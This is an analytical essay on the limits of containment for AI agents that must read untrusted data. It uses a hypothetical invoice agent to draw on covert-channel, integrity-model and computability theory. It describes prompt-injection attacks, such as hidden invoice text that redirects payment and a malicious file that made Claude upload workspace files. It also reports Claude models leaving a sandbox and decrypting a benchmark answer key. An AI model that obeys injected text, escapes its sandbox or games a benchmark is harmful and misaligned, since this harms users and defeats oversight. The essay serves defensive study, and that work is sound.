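# The limits of containment when the threat arrives through data the system must read

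## Containment and the inputs a contained system has to read

Containment is the practice of limiting what a system can affect and what can affect it. Engineers contain software they do not trust, computers that run dangerous equipment and, in the last few years, AI systems that take actions on their own. Most containment works by cutting connections. Cutting every connection would protect a system from outsiders but also make it useless, so owners leave some open. An outsider who can send data through an open connection can still reach the system. This risk is harder to manage with language models, because almost any sentence they read can change what they do.

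### Terms

An office laptop on which staff cannot install programs is a mild case of containment. Isolation is containment by removing channels between a system and the rest of the world. A café isolates its card readers from customers' phones by keeping the readers off the network its customers use. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer or network and others. For example, a laboratory might keep the computer that runs an instrument off every network and have staff carry the results away on a memory stick. The *Glossary Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) includes manual transfer in its definition, describing an air gap as an interface with no physical connection, across which data moves "only manually, under human control". An air gap therefore slows input and puts a person in charge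 of it, but does not stop it. Stuxnet, the malicious program that reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, is the best-known case of something crossing an air gap.

A sandbox is a restricted software environment that limits what a program can reach. The *Sandbox* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web browser and usually could not access the computer's files or network. Scripts on today's web pages run under similar limits.

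Such measures protect confidentiality and integrity, among other properties. Confidentiality means that protected information does not flow out; a clinic's patient records stay with the clinic. Integrity means that untrusted information does not improperly change what a system holds or does; a pupil cannot alter the grades in the school's database. The definition of integrity depends on the word "improperly". NIST's *integrity* entry has the same qualifier, in a phrase taken from US law, "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". An engineer can often check confidentiality by tracing where the data went. Integrity is harder to check when a system's whole job is to respond to what outsiders write, because their data should have effects and the engineer has to decide whether those effects were the right ones.

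An interpreter is anything that turns data into behaviour. A PDF viewer turns bytes into a page on a screen, and a language model turns a prompt into a reply. A clerk who reads a letter and makes a phone call in response is an interpreter too.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a code shell. An everyday example is an assistant that reads a mailbox and books meetings. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government cyber agencies, adds that such systems are meant to run without continuous human intervention.

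In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no built-in line between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, no matter who wrote it. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. Agents built on language models inherit this weakness. Placing text in data an agent reads so that the agent acts for the text's author is called indirect prompt injection.

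The CV is also a required input, meaning data a system must read to do its job, whoever wrote it. And it is untrusted data, meaning someone outside the operator's control may have written or altered it. The difficulty arises when data is both required and untrusted. Some data is only one of these. A shop's ordering system needs the shop's own price list and can trust it, while spam is untrusted and nobody needs it.

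### The invoice agent

A hypothetical company receives invoices from several hundred suppliers. An agent reads each invoice, finds the matching order and proposes a payment, which an accounts clerk approves or rejects. The agent runs in a sandbox, and the people who built it removed every capability they could.

| Channel | Sandbox | Who is at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| The open web | Blocked | Anyone |
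| Outgoing email and messages | Blocked | Anyone |
| The bank and the payment system | Blocked | Only the clerk can release money |
| Passwords and files outside the invoice folder | Blocked | Company staff |
| Memory of earlier invoices | Blocked; each invoice starts a fresh session | Authors of earlier invoices |
| Task instructions | Let in | The company |
| Orders and the supplier register | Let in, read-only | Company staff, partly repeating what suppliers told them |
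| Invoices, as PDF files | Let in | Suppliers, or anyone who passes for one |
| The proposal: payee, bank account, amount, date and a short reason | Let out | The clerk |

Real products come close to this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in the company's Business Central accounting software that collects PDF invoices from a mailbox, identifies the vendor and drafts a purchase invoice, for up to 500 invoices a day. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent never posts an invoice without a person's approval, and the company has tested it against malicious invoice content. Any new vendor record the agent creates stays blocked until someone clears it, usually after phoning the vendor's finance department.

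Microsoft also recommends a mailbox that vendors cannot see, so that employees look at each invoice before the agent does. Fewer people can then send the agent a file, but the agent still reads the supplier's words because the employee forwards the supplier's PDF.

Developers are also testing agents on closely related work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which measures how well language models build agents, includes a task to screen 60 supplier invoices and flag those a person should stop. It treats missing a bad invoice as the serious error.

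The imaginary company has good reason to keep payment authority out of the sandbox. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The invoice agent has very little authority to misuse, since it only submits a proposal for a clerk to read.

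### Three routes of influence

An outsider can influence a contained system through what it reads. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting agents while they run, describes this happening to an invoice assistant. Text hidden in a legitimate-looking invoice causes the assistant to replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. The assistant can stay inside its sandbox throughout, and the money still goes to the attacker if nobody catches the change.

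A contained system might also learn enough from its inputs to defeat its confinement. The system itself is then the threat, even if every supplier is honest. The invoice agent, for example, might infer from its files and error messages what software surrounds it, and find a gap in its confinement. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes milder cases in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task, and have recognised the benchmark they were running on and used that knowledge to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic presents these as overeager attempts to get the work done. These cases make it plausible that a capable model will use whatever it can learn about its surroundings, but they don't show how much it could learn from invoices alone.

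The remaining route out of containment is through the people who must read the system's output. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved roughly 93% of the agent's permission requests and paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the percentage alone does not show that anyone approved something harmful, but it does suggest that a bad proposal will reach someone who is used to agreeing. Microsoft's agent attaches tips to its drafts explaining why it filled in a field as it did, and the company says the tips help users trust the agent's work. The tips are sensible for an honest draft, but they also let the agent write directly to the person who can approve the invoice.

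These routes can combine through channels the company chose to keep. A supplier's text may influence the agent's written reason, which may then persuade the clerk.

### What isolation leaves behind

Isolation can remove any channel into a system that its work does not depend on, but it has to leave the channels the work requires. If outsiders can write into any of those, further isolation will not shut them out unless it also stops the work. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) was concerned with programs that leak their users' data, and it had already dismissed total isolation as impractical.

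The argument applies to whole channels, not individual items. The company can reject an invoice that lacks a date, but it cannot stop accepting invoices altogether. To reject only the hostile ones, it needs a way to tell them apart. It can't do this by checking whether the text changed what the agent did, because legitimate text does that too. As Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, there is little point in retrieving material that doesn't influence the answer.

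*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a design for checking an agent's actions against the origin of the data behind them, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill described in a file. The payee, amount and subject of the payment all come from the file, and the correct verdict is to allow the payment because the user asked for it. The file contains no commands and nothing addressed to an AI, but the same could be true of a forged bill. It would differ from the real one in whose bank account the number belongs to, and the agent cannot establish that from the bill alone.

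The channel that remains is not necessarily dangerous, since a narrow enough one might carry too little to do harm. LangSec's *The Tower of Babel*, the home page of a research programme on how software handles input, argues that the only path to trustworthy software is to treat valid inputs as a formal language and to build the input-handling code as a recognizer for that language. The company could do this by replacing PDFs with a form that holds a supplier number, an order number and an amount, and by taking the bank account from its own register. A hostile supplier could still misstate the amount or name the wrong order, but a simple comparison with the order book would catch much of that. The drawback is that suppliers must use the form and people must handle every unusual case. With inputs this simple, the company might also no longer need a language model.

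Another option is to give the system that reads untrusted data too few privileges to do serious harm. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A supplier may request payment but not issue it, so an agent that reads suppliers' invoices should be able to do no more than request payment. The invoice agent nearly meets this rule. Its one advantage over the supplier is that the clerk sees its requests as coming from the company's own assistant, and may well read them less suspiciously than a stranger's letter. David C expects some risk to remain after any such measure, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

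Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* states the optimistic view more strongly. Anthropic writes that with Claude Code's sandbox, even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated", and a compromised agent cannot steal the user's login keys. The May 2026 account describes a case in another product, Claude Cowork, in which the sandbox did not prevent data theft. A malicious file in a user's workspace carried hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox, which Anthropic says "worked perfectly", had to permit the address used for the upload because the product cannot function without it.

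The two statements are compatible. A sandbox can protect what lies outside it, but here the stolen files were inside and left through a channel the product required. The repair favours the optimists. Anthropic could not close the channel, so it narrowed it with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own credentials. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a hostile author can convey through what remains and how much the reader can do about it.

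### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem about programs applies to every program that fits its definitions, including those nobody has written yet, but it doesn't show how often problems occur in practice. Arguments about AI systems more capable than today's can't yet be tested on such systems, so they depend entirely on their premises.

Case reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Jarmak stresses this limit after finding that the containment evidence for coding agents consisted of incident reports and accounts from single organisations, with no controlled comparison of the practices the book recommends. Experiments give failure rates, but only for the systems and attacks the experimenters chose. A defence that passes these tests may still fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence.

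Observing deployed systems shows how real users and attackers behave, but misses whatever the records do not capture. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned input has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request, so counts drawn from logs probably run low. Designs with proofs offer the firmest assurance, but only for the property proved and under the proof's assumptions. For the invoice agent, such a proof might establish that no invoice can change which bank account receives the money, without establishing whether the company owed it.

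## Covert-channel theory and the difference between leaks and influence

Lampson wrote his 1973 note for people who shared a large computer and ran each other's programs on it. A customer gives private data to a service, which is a program that somebody else wrote and owns. Lampson considered it settled that the customer could keep the service away from all other data. He asked whether the customer could also keep the service from passing the private data to the program's owner, and he called this the confinement problem. The company with the invoice agent is such a customer, and a language model from an outside developer is such a service.

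### Lampson's leaks and rules

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. A service with a memory can hold the data until its owner next calls it. It can write a file that the owner reads later, or send the owner a message. A less obvious leak uses file locks, which stop one program from opening a file while another is using it. The service doesn't need to write anything in the file; it opens and closes the file in a pattern, and the owner's program checks whether the file is free.

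The bill is another leak, because the owner has to receive a copy. If the service may charge any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, it can send any of 1,024 messages through its choice of sum. That is ten bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), enough to identify one name in a list of a thousand. Lampson thought a restricted form of bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reducing it to zero would take much more.

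A service can also leak data through system load. A program that computes heavily slows down the others on the same machine, so the service could compute heavily for one second to signal a 1 and idle for one second to signal a 0. Its owner could read the signal by running another program at the same time and measuring that program's speed. Other users add noise, but codes from information theory can get a message through it. Lampson concluded that any nonzero effect on performance is enough to transmit the message, though it may arrive very slowly.

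He sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can change and an outside program can read, including file locks. Legitimate channels carry something the service is supposed to send, like the bill. Covert channels, like system load, were never meant to carry information. Millen writes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists now count storage channels as covert too, and treat a message concealed in a legitimate channel as "information hiding".

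The invoice agent meets Lampson's first requirement, that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. His next rule, total isolation, would stop every leak by forbidding a confined program to call any other program. He rejects it as impractical because the operating system is also a program, and ordinary software calls it all the time. The file-lock leak needs only a routine request to open a file, and the load leak needs no explicit request at all, because the operating system steps in whenever it shares out memory or processor time. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Confinement Problem* that a totally isolated program could deliver no results and use no processor, storage or network.

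The first relaxation, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or confines it as well. Since nobody can confine the operating system, the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and block every path through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find all these paths in a system of even moderate complexity.

Lampson proposes masking for the bill and the system load, which means that the customer determines what goes into those channels. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees but cannot hide a message in the amount. The operating system must enforce the customer's specification by making the program's visible behaviour fit it, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson expected this to take a lot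 of computing resources. For a customer who can accept some leakage, he suggests the less demanding option of limiting how much a covert channel can carry.

### Measuring and limiting a leak

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information, in bits per second. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, uses a definition that goes back to Claude Shannon. If N(t) is the number of different messages a sender can transmit in exactly t seconds, then the capacity is

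C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t grows without limit.

In the load example each signal takes one second, so N(t) is 2 to the power t and the capacity is 1 bit per second. If instead a 0 takes one second and a 1 takes two, every message starts with either a 0, which leaves t − 1 seconds, or a 1, which leaves t − 2. Therefore N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). N(t) eventually grows by a factor of about 1.618 each second, and log₂ 1.618 is about 0.69, so the channel carries at most 0.69 bits per second. Gligor applied the method to Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, on an IBM personal computer. One channel, which worked by filling and freeing a table of files, had a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. Another, based on directories, had a capacity of 0.512. These figures are upper limits, because the method assumes no noise and no time lost synchronizing sender and receiver.

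Researchers already disagreed about whether closing such channels was practical. In his 1975 reply to Lampson, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Lipner wrote that the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little penalty, but that time was a harder problem. He suggested giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, so that it cannot tell when another program is slowing it down. But users can also perceive time from outside the system, as Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* notes. Lipner judged that closing the covert channel would impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook's *Confinement*, 2009) and might be impossible wherever programs share hardware.

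According to an account on Multicians, a site about the Multics operating system, closing one timing channel would have required the scheduler to reserve processor time for the more secret programs and leave the processor idle when they didn't need it. Limiting a channel turned out to hurt performance less. Gligor reports that "fuzzy time", which randomly blurs the clock that programs see, slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%. That doesn't contradict Lipner, because fuzzy time reduces the leak without closing it.

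The US government also chose to limit leaks. The Department of Defense (1985) issued criteria for evaluating secure computers, usually called the Orange Book, which include a section titled *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The table lists the guideline's thresholds and how long a channel at each rate would take to leak a 64-bit encryption key. The last row is a limit Gligor proposed for systems whose keys last for an eight-hour session.

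| Rate (bits per second) | Guidance | Time to leak a 64-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Anything faster is "high" | 0.64 seconds |
| 1 | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 64 seconds |
| 0.1 | The system should be able to log the use of anything faster, where possible | 10 minutes 40 seconds |
| 0.002 | Gligor's limit for short-lived keys | 8 hours 53 minutes |

The department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. Millen points out that those terminals have almost disappeared, while some channels in shared hardware run at thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. Gligor makes a more basic objection, that no single threshold suits every system. He compares the keys with a collection of 10,000 satellite images. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image and would leak less than 0.2%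 of the collection in an hour. He considers that threat negligible, even though the channel is 100,000 times faster than one that would ruin the key system.

Capacity is a useful measure here because the customer knows what the secret is and roughly how long. A company that worried only about its invoice agent leaking supplier prices could make a similar calculation. The company would find it much harder to say how many bits of a supplier's text the agent can safely read.

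### The injury Lampson set aside

Lampson names two ways a service can still injure a customer who has blocked all unauthorised access. It can leak the customer's data, or it "may not perform as advertised". He discusses the second only briefly, saying that it seems to have no general technical solution "short of program certification", which means establishing in advance that the program does what it should. The rest of the note is about leaks.

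A hostile invoice causes the kind of harm Lampson set aside, in which a service does its job badly. When text in an invoice causes the agent to propose the wrong bank account, no secret has to leave the company. Lampson was thinking of a service that fails because of the person who wrote it, but the invoice agent can fail because of a person who only wrote something it read. His rules don't help, because even under total isolation, which forbids calls to other programs, the agent can read the invoice it was given and get the answer wrong.

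Lampson saw one consolation in bad performance, which is that it leaves evidence. The customer can use the incorrect output to claim compensation, while a leak generally leaves no sign. This is only partly true of the invoice agent. The wrong account number will be in the records, and the real supplier will eventually ask for the money. But a wrong output is evidence only to someone who knows what the right one was, and the customer would have to claim compensation from a thief who may be hard to find.

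Masking works on the bill because the customer can calculate the proper sum, and it has a counterpart for input. If the company could likewise calculate each invoice from its own order, it could pay without reading the supplier's document. Some buyers do this, under an arrangement called self-billing. It fails for exactly the invoices that contain new information, such as a part delivery, a changed price or a new bank account, which are the ones the company most needs to read.

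A program cannot leak a secret it has never read, so an owner can prevent the leak by keeping the secret away from the program. But as Purdue University's lecture on Biba notes, a program can introduce bad information without reading any. It might write down the wrong number. Protecting integrity therefore always involves some trust in the program, even when every input is good.

### From secrecy levels to integrity levels

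Military computer security began with secrecy. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the mathematical model that now carries their names. It assigns a level, such as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, to every file and to every program acting for a user. Crowell and colleagues give its two main rules in their usual short forms:

- **No read up.** A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
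- **No write down.** A program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

A program at the Secret level can read Confidential and Secret files and write to Secret and Top Secret ones. The limit on writing is there for programs that nobody has checked. If a Secret user runs a hostile program by mistake, it can read Secret files but cannot copy their contents to a lower level.

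The guarantee covers only the paths in the model. Millen recalls proving that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula rules. The kernel's designer then explained how a secret program could signal to a less secret one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model did not include the quota. In laboratory experiments, researchers have since carried data out of air-gapped computers by similarly unplanned paths.

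Neither rule restricts what comes in. A member of the public may write to a secret file, and a secret program may read anything the public writes. This suits a spy agency, which wants to read as much as it can, but the rules don't protect the company from a forged invoice.

Kenneth Biba took up that side of the problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Almost anyone may read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. A single secrecy level cannot express both requirements. Biba gave each program and each file a separate integrity level, based on the damage that sabotage could do, and listed supplying false data among the threats.

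His strict integrity policy turns the Bell–LaPadula rules upside down. Writing il(s) for the integrity level of a program s, and il(o) for that of a file o, it has these conditions:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- s may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

Under Biba's policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. A third condition stops it from calling on a program at a higher level. Biba proved that information can never move to a higher level under these rules. If a program reads one file and writes another, the second file's level is no higher than the program's, and the program's is no higher than the first file's. The same holds at every further step, so the last file in a chain ranks no higher than the first. Fred Cohen later used this policy in his work on computer viruses.

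### What happens when the low-integrity data is required

The invoice agent cannot work under the strict policy. Suppose the company gives suppliers' documents a low level and its own orders and payment records a high one. An agent at the high level is not allowed to open an invoice. An agent at the low level can open it and read the orders, but everything it writes is low-level data. If the company applies the same rule to its accounts clerk, the clerk is not allowed to read the agent's proposal.

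Assigning levels differently cannot fix this, because Biba's proof shows that a payment record influenced by an invoice can rank no higher than the invoice. But the company reads invoices to decide what to pay, so it must either treat its payment records as no more trustworthy than data from a stranger or allow an exception. An honest invoice causes the same problem as a forged one, because the level depends on who could have written the data, not on its contents.

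MITRE also published Biba's more flexible low-water-mark policy. Here a program may read anything, but reading untrusted data lowers the program's own level:

new il(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

The agent would start the day at the company's level and drop to the supplier's when it opened its first invoice. It could still read the order book but could no longer write to anything above the supplier's level. This is close to the rule about dropping privileges that David C repeats.

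Biba found that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program's level can only fall, so reading something harmless-looking may leave it unable to write to the files it needs. Only a restart restores its level. The invoice agent already starts a new session for each invoice, so one supplier's text doesn't lower the agent's level for the next. But each session begins with reading an invoice, so the agent always ends up at the supplier's level. The clerk would drop to that level too on reading the proposal, and would be unable to release the payment.

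In another version, a file's integrity level also drops when a program whose level has dropped writes to it. Biba noted that this makes improper changes apparent but doesn't prevent them, and he thought it poorly suited to a computer system because everything might drop to the lowest level. Labels that record which untrusted data has affected a value have since reappeared in information-flow control for AI agents.

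Biba's ring policy drops the restriction on reading. A program may read data at any level, but it may not write to or call on anything above its own level. Windows Vista used a related protection when it ran Internet Explorer at a low integrity level, so that a web page that took over the browser should still have been unable to change system files. For a program at a high level, though, the ring policy leaves the main risk in place. Biba made the program responsible for validating what it reads and said that someone would have to verify that it does, which is the same requirement as Lampson's program certification.

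Covert channels can also carry influence inward. Gligor describes an accounts-payable program that prints cheques at a high integrity level and contains hidden hostile code. The code contacts a user at a lower level, who then sends it instructions through a covert channel to control which cheques the program prints. This attack requires both hostile code inside the program and a forbidden channel to reach it. An attacker targeting the invoice agent needs neither, because the company installed the agent and delivers the attacker's message to it.

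### Certifying the exception

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed a way to make the exception safe. They compared military security with the practices of businesses, which had protected their accounts from fraud and error long before computers. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

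Clark and Wilson divide data into protected items, whose integrity the system maintains, such as a ledger, and unprotected items, such as whatever someone types at a keyboard. Only certified procedures may change the protected items. Under their rule for input, a procedure that accepts unprotected data must, for any possible value, either convert it into a valid protected item or reject it. A person certifies the procedure in advance, and the computer prevents anyone from bypassing it. Clark and Wilson also call for separation of duties, so that no one person can complete a transaction alone. The clerk's approval of the agent's proposals is an example of this separation.

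This suits the company better than Biba's strict policy because it lets untrusted data become trusted through a conversion procedure that someone has checked. That check is manageable for the simple form that could replace PDF invoices. A programmer can show that the procedure correctly compares every possible entry with the supplier register and the order book, and rejects nonsense. But a supplier who delivered only 80 of the 100 chairs ordered can still submit a valid form billing for all 100.

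Free text is much harder to certify because the rule must hold for "any possible value". Testing the agent on ten thousand invoices, including hostile ones, shows only how it handled those ten thousand. A procedure that rejected every free-text invoice would satisfy the rule, but it would not process any of them.

Instead, the language model could read the invoice and fill in the form, and the company could certify only the next step, in which a conventional program checks the entries as before. This is worth doing, since the program could still take every bank account from the register. But suppose an order has £2,000 remaining and an honest reading of the invoice would give £1,000. If hidden text leads the model to enter £1,900, the form passes every check, because the certificate covers only which entries are allowed and £1,900 is within the amount remaining.

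To certify the reading as well, someone would have to specify the right entries for every text a supplier might send, then show that the model always produces them. Even the first step isn't feasible for ordinary business prose, because two experienced clerks can read the same untidy invoice and disagree about what the supplier is asking for.

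## Computability theory and the sorting of harmful from harmless input

A company that cannot certify how its agent reads invoices might instead try to screen out harmful ones before the agent sees them. Computer owners likewise want to run useful programs and block harmful ones. Cohen (1987) showed in *Computer Viruses* that no screening program can always tell the two apart. Other researchers have since applied this kind of argument to file formats, AI agents and machines more intelligent than people.

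### How a virus reaches everyone

Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. He traced its spread to sharing, transitivity and general interpretation. Sharing means information can pass from one user to another. Transitivity means that if information can pass from Ann to Bob and from Bob to Carol, it can pass from Ann to Carol, whether or not Bob knows he is passing it on. General interpretation means a recipient's computer can treat any information it receives as a program and run it.

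Suppose Ann shares an infected program with Bob. When Bob runs it, it has his permissions, so it can infect his other programs. Carol then runs one of Bob's programs, and the virus infects her programs too. It can reach everyone connected to Ann by a chain of sharing without breaking any access rules.

Users cannot protect themselves by accepting data and refusing programs, because Cohen found no fundamental distinction between the two. He wrote that "information only has meaning in its interpretation". For example, a person can edit a BASIC program as a text file, and software can run the same file as instructions.

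He tested the idea on a Unix system in 1983, hiding a virus in a new graphics program and announcing the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five attacks he gained full rights over the system in under an hour, and the quickest took less than five minutes. In 1984 he demonstrated a virus on a Univac computer that enforced the Bell–LaPadula secrecy rules. It moved from a lower secrecy level to a higher one without exploiting any flaw, because those rules allow information to move upwards.

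### Why no detector is always right

Any virus detector must sometimes fail. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proves this by supposing that a perfect detector exists, one that can examine any program and correctly report whether it is a virus. An attacker could then write a program that contains the detector and runs it on the program's own code. The program infects other files if the detector reports that it is harmless, and infects nothing if the detector reports a virus. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect one cannot exist. Whether a program is a virus is therefore an undecidable question, which means that no program can answer it correctly, in a finite time, for every possible input.

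Detecting a virus by watching what a program does runs into the same difficulty as inspecting its code. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into something a computer can run. A compiler fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, but it does this only when someone gives it the right text. To predict whether the compiler will behave like a virus, a detector would have to determine whether the text is harmful, which is the original problem.

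The proof does not rule out detecting a particular virus. Cohen's example virus put the same number at the start of every file it infected, so a simple check for that number would catch it, though an attacker who knew about the check could change the number. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch many others, which is roughly what antivirus software does today.

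### The ways out and their costs

Infection requires sharing, transitivity and general interpretation together, so an owner can prevent it by restricting any one of them enough. Isolation, which eliminates sharing, was the only policy Cohen considered provably safe, but it prevents people from benefiting from anyone else's work, and under it the invoice company could not accept any invoices.

A less drastic policy limits sharing and transitivity, so that information can travel only a short way. Cohen describes a system that adds one to a file's count each time the file passes between users, and blocks any file whose count is too high. With a limit of one, Carol could accept Bob's own files without worrying about whom Bob had trusted. Cohen also describes keeping a list of everyone who has influenced a file, so that Carol's computer could refuse anything of Ann's that Bob had not certified.

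Doing such tracking exactly is an NP-complete problem, so in practice the known exact methods become too slow as the system grows. Faster methods have to be cautious and block some harmless files, and Cohen expected a system that used them to gradually become isolated. The invoice company also cannot count how many people handled a document before the supplier sent it. Even a perfect count would not help if the supplier were the attacker.

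The remaining option is to give up general interpretation. In what Cohen calls a system with "fixed first order functionality", nobody can alter the programs and the programs cannot use information to make decisions. His example is a system that can only display files. It cannot spread an infection, but nobody can develop software on it either. An invoice agent restricted in this way would show the clerk each invoice without proposing anything, and the clerk would still read whatever the supplier had written. Cohen left the path through the user out of his analysis, though he remarked that it is the one people most often ignore.

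Preventing changes to the interpreter is not enough to stop a virus. A virus can spread among BASIC programs while the interpreter that runs them stays exactly as its maker shipped it. Likewise, an invoice can change how a language model handles it without changing anything inside the model.

### Inputs as formal languages

Many cases fall between displaying a file and running it as a program. Language-theoretic security (LangSec), which treats valid inputs as a formal language, is an attempt to identify which of these cases are manageable. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all valid dates written as day, month and year, and its recogniser should accept every string in the set and reject all others.

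If the recogniser accepts input its programmers did not foresee, an attacker may be able to make the software perform computations of the attacker's choosing. The attack uses whatever the software already contains, including bugs and ordinary features. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues call this collection of parts a "weird machine" in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*. A malicious picture file, for instance, might contain no ordinary program and still act as one when a faulty viewer opens it.

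How hard an input is to check depends on the kind of language it belongs to. The table draws on *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011).

| Kind of language | Example | Can a program always tell whether an input is valid? | Can a program always tell whether two recognisers accept the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Messages of a fixed length | Yes | Yes |
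| Context-free, deterministic | Simple nested data | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free, nondeterministic | Some ambiguous programming grammars | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Formats in which one field gives the length of another | Yes | No |
| Turing-complete | Formats that can express any computation | No | No |

The last column matters when one program checks a file and another acts on it. Digital certificates prove a website's identity to a browser, and Sassaman and colleagues describe one that contained several site names. One widely used library returned only the first name. Internet Explorer also accepted the certificate for two other sites, and Firefox accepted it for any site. The invoice company could have the same problem if its security filter and its agent extracted different text from the same PDF.

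Sassaman and colleagues list PDF among the formats whose validity is undecidable, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript. This classification depends on whether "valid" refers to a script's grammar, which a program can easily check, or to its behavior, which a program cannot always determine. Sassaman and colleagues hold that designers can make most input languages decidable. A company could start by refusing PDFs that contain scripts.

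A decidable format does not guarantee harmless content, however. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, a valid input can still carry hostile instructions in its content or formatting. A program can easily recognise an ordinary email as valid, but that check does not establish what a language model will do with the sentences in it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a name, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the value, so that the database never treats the value as a command. David C argues in his article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that language models have no such fix. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, mark which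 parts of a prompt are data or try to detect attacks, but all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never eliminate prompt injection as they can eliminate SQL injection. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises them to reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it could do. He thinks the most reliable protections are conventional software checks on what the system is allowed to do. He also fears a repeat of the decade of data leaks that followed when websites adopted SQL before their developers had dealt with injection.

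This is an engineer's argument from how the models work, and it leaves open whether training could make failures very rare. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical version. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers, by the same method whoever wrote the token. Suppose an observer sees one such list and has to guess whether it came from the company's instructions or from a supplier. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

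P = ½ (1 − TV).

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of the two sources' representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best method of guessing the source would be wrong 5% of the time. Both sources use words such as "pay", which have the same initial representation in each, so TV is below 1 at that stage. In later layers the model mixes in information from the surrounding text, which could separate the two sources. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains there, so their result for those layers depends on that assumption. They conclude that such a model cannot guarantee perfect prevention by itself, but they do not say how small the error could become. The theorem does not cover designs in which a separate program decides which actions to allow.

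One proposed security goal is that rewording or re-encoding a text without changing its meaning should not change what the model authorises. A stricter goal, giving untrusted text no influence at all, was rejected because it would rule out ordinary question answering. A detector that treated any influence as hostile would fail for the same reason, since legitimate invoices also change the model's answer.

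*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the more practical aim of having a model use untrusted text as information without letting that text change the model's goals, permissions or rules for using tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, qualified with "if attainable". Achieving this separation would protect the invoice agent from a hidden sentence that redirects its work, but not from a forged invoice, which need not contain any instructions.

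### Containing a superintelligence

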